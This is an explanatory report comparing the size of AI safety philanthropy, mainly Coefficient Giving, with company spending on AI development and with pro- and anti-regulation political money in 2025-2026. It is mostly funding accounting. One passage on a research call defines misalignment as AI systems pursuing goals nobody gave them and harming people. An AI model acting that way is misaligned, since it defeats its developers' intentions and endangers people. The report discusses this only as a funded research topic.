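# How AI safety philanthropy compares in size with spending on AI development and on accelerationist politics

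## What is being compared, and how should the money be counted?

AI safety philanthropy is money that foundations and individual donors give to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research, training, policy work and advocacy. People usually compare it with two other kinds of spending. Capabilities spending is money from companies, investors and governments to make AI systems more powerful or to build the computing capacity they run on. Accelerationist money is political and advocacy spending to promote rapid AI development and light regulation. Its backers usually call their position "pro-innovation".

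The sums matter because of a dispute over why so many people now think AI is dangerous. Critics allege a manufactured consensus, meaning that a few rich donors bought the appearance of expert alarm and that this apparent agreement would not have formed on the evidence alone. Defenders answer that the companies building AI, and the political groups on their side, have far more money.

### The parties

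The largest safety funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles it along with a dozen others. The others include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and more recently from Moskovitz too. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Manifund also makes grants in this field, and many of the figures in its bulletin are estimates, marked as such.

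Many people in these organizations came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out where money and careers do the most good. The field they entered was tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when the organization began funding this work. The tie to effective altruism persists, and one stated purpose of Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund is to strengthen the movement.

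The development side includes the frontier companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and chip companies, above all Nvidia, sell the processors. Much of the money on this side is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. Venture investors buy shares in young AI companies. Public research agencies fund university AI research of all kinds, including some on safety. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly run AI Forge, which funds university work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

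A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. When it openly supports or opposes a candidate, it reports the cost to the Federal Election Commission as an independent expenditure. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may engage in politics and does not have to publish its donors, so public records give only a minimum count of who funds politics.

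*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies three factions that spent substantial money on the 2026 US midterm elections. The Leading the Future network, backed by the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants one federal law to override state AI laws. The Public First network, with money from Anthropic and its staff, wants binding rules on frontier AI companies. A looser set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, draws on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and objects mainly to who controls AI.

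### Rules for counting

The useful unit for this comparison is dollars per year, because it is easy to compare one side's wealth with the other side's spending by accident. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is wealth, while the grants it pays out in 2026 are annual spending. A chip company's market value is also wealth, so it isn't comparable to a foundation's annual grants. Multi-year sums have to be converted to annual amounts. When the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to safety work over three to seven years, Manifund converted it to roughly €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund's grant database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, but its dated grants go back to 2007, so that total isn't comparable to a single year of a company's data center budget. Wealth still deserves a separate mention, since a politician may defer to a donor who could spend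 a great deal but so far hasn't.

Promised money also differs from paid money. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the standard statistics on foreign aid, defines a commitment as a firm written obligation to provide a specified amount, with the necessary funds available. A disbursement is the release of the funds, or the purchase of goods or services for the recipient. According to the OECD's *Concept of commitment in DAC statistics* (2022), aid totals are based mainly on disbursements and on a measure called grant equivalents, while analysts often use commitments to see which sectors receive aid.

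That practice suits AI philanthropy as well, because commitments can far exceed payments. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programs, about four times the nearly $200 million it had paid out. Most of the commitments had a remit wider than AI safety. Where funders publish only their commitments, as many do, the best substitute is to spread each grant evenly over its term and say that the yearly figure is an estimate.

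The corresponding mistake in politics is to count money raised as money spent. Gage reports that Leading the Future finished the 2026 elections with more than $20 million left, so its fundraising total overstates what it spent on them. If the group spends the remainder in 2028, adding that spending to the earlier fundraising total would count the same dollars twice.

Some gifts aren't cash. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but the right valuation is debatable. The OECD rule counts goods and services at their cost to the provider, which could be well below what a laboratory would pay, because the market price of computing time includes a profit margin. Both figures are legitimate, since the cost to Nvidia measures what it gave up and the market price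 measures what the researchers received.

Equity investments are harder to count. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in those companies. Cash invested in an AI safety company should count as safety money, but be listed as investment, separately from grants. The donated shares should not count as safety money, even though they come from an AI safety funder and their value may depend on AI.

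### Why one ratio settles nothing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company spends $1 billion on data centers and $10 million on politics, while donors on the other side spend $10 million on safety research and $10 million on politics. The company outspends the donors by about 50 to 1 overall, but they spend the same amount on politics. A critic who says the donors are a serious political force and a defender who says industry money dwarfs theirs would both be right, because the critic is counting political spending and the defender is counting all spending.

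Data center spending buys concrete, power equipment and chips, and the owner expects to earn the money back from customers. These purchases don't change anyone's opinion about AI risk. Advocacy money pays for advertisements, reports and staff time with legislators, and a few million dollars of it can matter in a field where few others are spending. Such activity can be cheap. The *Grants* page of BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people for AI safety work, lists $4.3 million in rapid grants, its smallest type, across 1,359 awards. That is about $3,200 each, for things like running an event or testing an idea.

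So the comparison has to match research with research and election spending with election spending. Money in one area can still affect another. Revenue from AI products can pay for lobbyists, and research grants can produce the experts whom journalists later quote. The ratio of total spending is relevant to how much each side could spend if it chose to, and to how much of society's effort goes into making AI stronger rather than making it safe, but it is weak evidence about who persuaded whom.

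### BlueDot Impact and the money that counts twice

In regranting, one grantmaker gives a donor's money to another, which then passes it on to the final recipients. Adding up both grantmakers' totals counts that money twice, so safety philanthropy looks bigger than it is.

Good Ventures records a grant of $25,649,888 over three years to BlueDot for general support. It lists the whole sum under June 2025 among its grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks". BlueDot also makes grants. Manifund counted $9.15 million of these by November 1, 2026, nearly all from that year, and projects about $11 million for the full year. Manifund's overview table gives Coefficient and BlueDot separate rows. Coefficient's 2025 figure in that table includes $85.0 million from the fund that covers grants like the one to BlueDot, so it almost certainly includes that grant.

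Assume for a moment that BlueDot pays for all its grants out of Coefficient's money, and ignore whatever it gives away in 2027. In millions of dollars, three ways of counting then give these results:

| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in the award year, plus BlueDot's grants | 25.65 | 11.00 | 0 | 36.65 |
| Grant spread over three years, plus BlueDot's grants | 8.55 | 19.55 | 8.55 | 36.65 |
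| Grant spread over three years, BlueDot's grants left out | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 | 25.65 |

The simple total is 43 percent too high because it counts both the original grant and the regrants made from it. The award-year method also hides this double counting from anyone who looks at one year at a time, since it records the original grant in 2025 and the regrants in 2026. Spreading the original grant over several years fixes the timing but puts both copies of the money in the same year.

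The actual overlap is harder to determine. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, so the 2025 grant is a little over a third of its funds. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had also given about $5 million over two years through *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024). General support is not earmarked for particular activities, and BlueDot also runs courses and employs staff. If its regrants draw on all its donors in proportion, about $4 million of the $11 million repeats the 2025 grant. The rest comes from other gifts and is double-counted only if the total includes those gifts.

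Programs can also move between organizations. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications to its career-transition program jointly with BlueDot, while keeping the final decision. In September the program moved to BlueDot, supported by a grant from Coefficient. A person who might have appeared on Coefficient's list in June would appear on BlueDot's in October, and BlueDot would seem to be growing partly because an older funder had transferred a program to it.

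The way to avoid double counting is to measure the total by what leaves the original donors, measure who received it by where it arrives, and never add the two figures. Manifund acknowledges that its rows may repeat money, but thinks the repeats shouldn't change the overall picture much. That is right for BlueDot, whose $11 million is about 1 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient is allocating to catastrophic risks in 2026. Longview is a bigger concern because a gift made on its advice can appear in both its total and the donor's.

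These totals can't be exact. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the cause labels in Trace and that some may be wrong. For funders that don't report, it fills gaps with its best guesses. It attributes $47 million in lifetime giving to one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but can itemize only 9 percent of it. The line between AI safety and other causes is also imprecise. Manifund counts all of Coefficient's $85.0 million from the catastrophic-risk fund as AI safety money, although that fund also supports work on other risks, and BlueDot's own grants extend to biosecurity.

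### Hard cases

Frontier AI companies employ researchers to make AI systems controllable. Spending on their salaries may reduce severe harm as much as any grant, but the money comes from the employer rather than a donor, and the employer decides what they work on. Counting these salaries as philanthropy would overstate how much donors give, while counting them as capabilities spending would understate how much the industry spends on safety. The salaries need their own category, and so does government money for safety research.

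Some safety research also improves products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed methods for training AI on human judgments partly to get systems to do what people want, and those methods later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people pay for. No accounting rule can divide such spending between safety and product development, so the workable test is the funder's stated purpose. This test is weak because companies have an incentive to describe product work as safety work. It is more reliable for foundations, which don't sell AI models, but they can also fund both sides. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund describes the foundation's broader AI portfolio as leaning toward beneficial uses and faster capabilities, so only the safety program should count as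 safety spending.

Anthropic, a frontier company, gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of the Public First network. The money comes from the AI industry but opposes the accelerationist side. A critic might add that a company can profit from rules that burden its rivals more than itself. It makes sense to record source and aim separately and to keep the gift out of AI safety philanthropy, which covers only foundations and individual donors. Gage also points out that the usual labels for aim, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", hide the factions behind them, and a "pro-safety" total includes the populist groups along with people who fear a catastrophe. A teachers' union that gives to a populist group may only want less corporate control over AI, so its gift is little evidence of whether safety donors' money achieved anything.

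## How much do philanthropists spend on AI safety?

Philanthropists committed roughly $460 million to $560 million to AI safety in 2025 and are on course to commit $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion in 2026. Payments in 2026 will be lower than commitments, probably between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion, because many of the new grants run for several years. Most of the money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

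The table takes the figures in Manifund's bulletin of November 1, 2026, and sets a corrected range beside each, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025, bulletin | 2025, corrected | 2026, bulletin | 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 351–409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0–130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 30–60 | 200 | 100–200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 15–30 | 100 | 50–100 |
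| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | 100 | 60–100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30–35 | 64 | 55–64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 13 | 40 | 22–37 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10–20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0–7 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers) | no figure | no figure | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
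| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **566** | **456–564** | **1,852** | **1,362–1,723** |

The bulletin's own columns add up to about $0.57 billion and $1.85 billion. Several of the corrections are guesses, but Coefficient gives more than all the other funders combined, so its figure affects the totals most.

### Coefficient's billion

The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds in Coefficient Giving's public grants database, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general. The sum includes the second fund's grants for other risks, but it leaves out grants missing from the database. Coefficient counted more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone in 2025, while the database shows 189 for the entire AI fund. The database's 2025 total for the second fund also fell from $97 million to $85 million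 in two weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Coefficient Giving's own total is better evidence. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The corrected range for 2025 is $351 million to $409 million, with the upper figure coming from the database.

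Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to the same kinds of work in 2026. That total seems to exclude pandemic preparedness, because Coefficient's own pages count biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026. The corrected column therefore leaves the billion unchanged. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would mean subtracting the part for pandemic preparedness. Coefficient's director of AI governance gave a similar figure in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). He expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus other donors' money. The billion may be too low, because Coefficient's description of the total doesn't mention policy grants.

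Outsiders can trace only about half of the billion, and for now the only evidence for the rest is Coefficient's own statement. The database shows $287 million for 2026 across the two funds. Manifund identifies three large grants that the database lacks: $160 million to a new research organization called Resolution, more than $70 million to the laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These bring the total to about $527 million. A delay in publishing could explain much of the gap, since Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

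It's also unclear whether the billion includes the equity investments whose shares Coefficient donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects those investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure includes some of them, grants are lower by that amount.

### Corrections to the other funders

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the weakest estimate in the table. Manifund based it on a June 2026 statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, with more to come. That program covers the safety of AI models, defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. As of November 1, the foundation hadn't published a list of recipients. The corrected range therefore runs from zero, which counts only grants with a known recipient, to $130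 million. Some of the biological work might well qualify as AI safety if it aims to stop people from using AI to make weapons, but nobody can judge that without seeing the grants.

Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. A figure of that size is plausible, because the lifetime total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, as Manifund noted in an earlier edition of the bulletin. The bigger problem is that Longview's total overlaps with its donors' own totals. Longview also works on nuclear weapons policy. The low figure halves Longview's total to allow for the overlap and the nuclear work, but the fraction is a guess.

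Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million in 2026 across interests that include animal welfare and democracy, so its low figure is also half of its total. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, wrote in an August job posting that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million. This may refer to money raised rather than granted, since the same posting gives $100 million in grants as the goal for 2027. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, though it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it possibly in 2025.

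Manifund gives two conflicting estimates of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving in 2026, $40 million in its table and $25 million in its Trace database. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million since 2023. It made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform, and the rows for the fund and for Manifund both include that money.

A clearer double count involves the Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund for small grants that closed in August 2026. It put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant round in which several donors share one panel of evaluators. The corrected column counts the $2 million once, under Lightcone Commons. The range for BlueDot allows for the Coefficient money that BlueDot regrants. The low figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund leave out a modest part of its giving, on the assumption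 that this part has nothing to do with AI. The low figure for Schmidt Sciences is based on no growth because, by November, the organization had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals.

The table omits some funding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7.1 million in grants in 2025. Halcyon Futures, which funds new organizations, publishes no annual totals, and private donors don't have to report anything. Recipients' announcements are little help because they mostly describe grants from funders already in the table. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group's announcement of its 2025 commitments, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters, and all three have their own rows.

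*Announcing Trace* reports that Trace covered $2.8 billion at its launch in August 2026. By November 1, it covered $700 million more. Some of the increase is new giving and some is older giving that the compilers had only just found or estimated, so it doesn't measure how much donors gave between those dates.

### From promises to yearly spending

Nearly every figure in the table is a commitment, which can cover several years of spending. This matters most for Coefficient Giving, which has moved to larger and longer grants. It reports that most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million it has ever made were made in 2026. Redwood got $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, got $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Counting grants by the year they were awarded puts all $138 million in 2026, though the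 two groups will spend only about $58 million of it in their first twelve months.

Coefficient doesn't publish the average length of its grants, so these estimates of its annual payments are rough. If it pays each year's commitments in two equal parts, one in the year of the award and one in the next, it paid about $260 million in 2025 and will pay about $676 million in 2026. If it pays in three equal parts, the 2026 figure is about $506 million. Using these estimates instead of the full $1 billion lowers the 2026 total for all funders from $1.4–1.7 billion to $0.9–1.4 billion. The lower range is better for comparing with a company's annual spending, and the higher one is better for judging how much money donors have decided to put behind the cause.

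A simpler reason for caution about 2026 is that Coefficient did not foresee the increase. In March its chief executive warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might prioritize long-term growth over immediate grants. Six months later, Coefficient was on track to nearly triple its AI giving.

### Growth since 2014

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that the field's spending grew from $1.75 million in 2014, spent by two institutes, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. It also loosely forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These figures count spending when the work happened, regardless of who paid for it. They include rough estimates for safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, at about $300,000 per researcher, so donors paid for less than the totals. Commitments in 2025 were roughly 43 to 54 times the 2017 forecast.

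Open Philanthropy's grants database showed about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 is almost eight times as much, but part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of work. The 2023 figure mostly covers research on the risks of advanced AI, while the 2025 figure also includes security and fieldbuilding.

Coefficient's technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2024 figure matches the 2023 figure only by coincidence, since they measure different things. Subtracting the technical giving from the wider totals leaves $122 million for other work in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. If giving to other work was already near $122 million in 2023, the change of scope explains about two-fifths of the $305 million increase, and the remaining three-fifths is real growth. This assumes that the technical figure and the wider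 total use compatible definitions, which seems likely but isn't certain.

The scope of Coefficient's commitments has stayed the same since 2024, and over that period they rose from $168 million to $351 million and then to more than $1 billion, a sixfold increase in two years. Funding for individual grantees has grown less sharply. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, and its yearly support has grown to at least 2.7 times the earlier rate.

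The amount of work has probably grown more slowly than the money. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top researchers, and both raise the cost of each project. Similarly, in the 2017 estimate, when a researcher moved from a nonprofit to a company, measured spending on their work rose about tenfold, even if they did the same work.

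The growth also owes little to people who only recently became worried about AI. In the earlier edition of its bulletin, Manifund noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly worried people. Beckers's fund has launched since then, but he gives about 1 percent as much per year as Coefficient.

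These donors could give much more. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into grants and investments in AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of people to choose the projects. He said that for each grantmaker Coefficient doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to reconcile with the fact that good groups wanted more money, and named five that could use an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups could do useful work with more money but wouldn't meet Coefficient's standard, while others were waiting for his staff to review them. Both may be right, since a funder with a high bar and few reviewers will leave money unspent even when decent projects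 need it.

### What the money pays for

Technical research is the largest identifiable category of spending. It made up 45 percent of Coefficient's $351 million in 2025, up from 27 percent of a smaller total the year before. Adding Schmidt Sciences' $10 million brings technical research to at least $167 million, or roughly a third of all philanthropic commitments that year. The true share is higher, because Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others also fund technical research but don't publish a clear breakdown.

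Much of the 2025 increase came through a single public call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) focused mainly on misalignment, the possibility that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Berger and Oehlsen put the call at $40 million in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Coefficient ended up committing nearly four times that to technical work over the year.

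Berger and Oehlsen divide Coefficient's AI grants into three kinds: visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility grants help people find out what AI systems can do, for example by testing whether a model can assist with cyber attacks. Safeguard grants support technical and policy measures against the worst outcomes, and capacity grants support people and institutions. These categories don't match the ones a critic would want, since visibility includes both laboratory tests and journalism, and safeguards include both software and proposed laws.

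The most visible capacity spending is on training. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student-run project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, whose first group had five fellows. MATS now takes several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety or security. The program admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so many alumni might have entered the field without it. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging just under $60,000, to people switching careers into AI safety or biosecurity.

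Donors' spending on influencing governments is harder to isolate and has to be added up from individual grants. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are jointly offering about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Most of those grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. If both funders report the whole $10 million, adding their totals will count it twice. Coefficient has hired a new head of AI policy in Washington but doesn't separate policy spending from the rest of its published AI total.

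Known media spending is small compared with the research budget. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million of its $7.1 million in 2025 grants to the media company HITRECORD. It also funds people who make online content about AI safety, but doesn't publish the amounts. Coefficient accepts media proposals under its capacity program. The known sums come to perhaps 1 percent of a year's commitments. The real share is certainly higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival that of technical research.

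### What $160 million buys

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, which works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The founding team also includes others from that institute and researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution says it aims for "higher confidence", meaning stronger reasons to believe an AI system is safe than today's methods can provide.

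Resolution can count on only part of its $160 million grant. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The announcement doesn't give the number of years the grant covers. Part of the base grant will go to outside researchers and shared services, which is another small case of regranting.

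Most of the rest will pay for people and computing. Resolution plans to offer salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. It will pay to use AI models for help with mathematical reasoning and buy chips for small and medium experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs. The hope is that AI can now do enough of the theoretical work for a well-funded team to move much faster than a university group. If it can't, the grant will still have paid for a large research group, and Resolution would consider evidence that alignment is hard a useful result.

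The base grant alone is about 16 times what the whole field spent in 2016. Coefficient also decided quickly, confirming the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to approve the initial $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

Small early grants helped make the large one possible. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people giving away money through Manifund. Manifund presents this in a fundraising appeal as proof that its approach works, and it picked the example because it turned out well. A fair test would also include grants from the same year that led nowhere.

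### One couple's share

Coefficient accounts for 73 to 77 percent of the corrected total for 2025 and 58 to 73 percent for 2026. Across all its causes, it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If those donors also supplied about a fifth of its AI grants, the couple supplied about 60 percent of all AI safety philanthropy that year.

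For 2026 the couple's share is probably between 60 and 76 percent. This estimate adds two smaller contributions to Muehlhauser's figure of $1 billion from Good Ventures alone. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Someone who saw only the list of funders would think these were independent sources of money. Jaan Tallinn, the best-known other individual donor, is giving $34 million and up to $10 million to the same two funds, respectively, or about 3 percent of the total.

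The field has a dozen funders but depends heavily on one fortune. Resolution has no other funder so far. Muehlhauser acknowledges that groups have trouble diversifying their funding because less money is available from anyone else. The list of funders also makes the field look safer from a downturn than it may be, since Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies.

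The number of people who choose the grants is also small. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, but both handle far less money than Coefficient.

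Critics have a reasonable concern about this concentration. If one couple pays for most of a field, researchers have a motive to avoid conclusions the couple would dislike, even if nobody asks them to. Berger and Oehlsen reply that Coefficient funds people who disagree with it and with each other. Groups it supported produced one paper finding that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and another finding that current models didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking about AI risk. These examples show that some people who took its money published conclusions that cut against its fears, but Coefficient chose the examples, so they can't show how common such disagreement is among its grantees.

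## How much do companies spend on building AI, and how much of it on safety?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. All AI safety philanthropists will probably pay out a total of $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion in the whole year. Capabilities spending in 2026 is about 7 to 1,100 times safety philanthropy, depending on what one counts. But the companies also do safety work, and Anthropic alone may spend nearly as much on it as all the donors combined.

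### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company plans to sell shares to the public, and US law requires it to file a prospectus, called an S-1, first. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. The third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $29 billion. If spending keeps quadrupling every year, it will be about $33 billion.

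The figures for 2025 are less certain. Epoch AI used projections obtained by the news site The Information, which showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, implying costs of $9.7 billion. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reproduces Epoch's estimate, puts the computing part at $6.8 billion. The true total was probably higher. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Adding the projected revenue gives costs above $12.5 billion. Part of the gap may be depreciation, which the projected loss excluded.

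In the filing, Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Tully explains that most of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which didn't involve spending any money. Without this and other non-cash items, such as shares given to employees, the company made an operating profit of $1.62 billion on $16.3 billion of revenue. Its costs on that basis were about $14.7 billion, three-fifths of which was for computing.

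Computing costs also cover both developing new models and running finished ones for customers, and only the first clearly counts as capabilities spending. The Information reported in January 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, or 60 percent of Epoch's computing total. That share may have fallen since, because more customers usually need more chips, and Tully calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from 67 cents in late 2025 to about two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. If research takes between one-third and two-thirds of the computing, Anthropic will spend $10 billion to $20 billion on research computing in 2026.

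OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It will probably list on the stock market in 2027, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. By You's estimate, OpenAI's computing costs triple each year, which would put its 2025 costs at about $17 billion. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, including salaries.

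According to an older Epoch estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research computing went to experiments, unreleased models and other development work rather than to the final training runs of released models.

### Why the cost of training a model is a poor guide

Journalists often describe the cost of AI by the price of training a single model. Outsiders usually estimate that price by guessing how many arithmetic operations the training took and multiplying by the cost of chip time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives a reason to distrust the results, writing that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to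 train, including some that advanced the frontier.

A run that size costs roughly $140 million to $210 million. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, at $2 to $3 each. Smaller runs can cost much less. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

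In a LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones could still exceed 10^26. backslashN also noted that Anthropic had confirmed the figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns by practicing tasks.

Safety donors' payments in 2026 could cover at least four training runs of 10^26 operations, but one such run costs less than 1 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the year. Comparing a year of philanthropy with one training run leaves out the experiments that made the run possible and most of the salaries. Kaplan's correction greatly affects estimates of what one model cost, but it hardly affects the company budgets above, because those come from accounts and contracts.

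### Data centers

Capital expenditure is much larger than any frontier company's budget. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, had just spent $37.5 billion in one quarter, a rate of $150 billion a year. These figures total $640 billion to $670 billion. By April, the biggest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI estimates total AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year.

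Much of this money has little to do with making AI more powerful. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all the cloud companies rent computers to banks, shops and hospitals for ordinary business. Axios notes that some of the spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch estimates that the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent.

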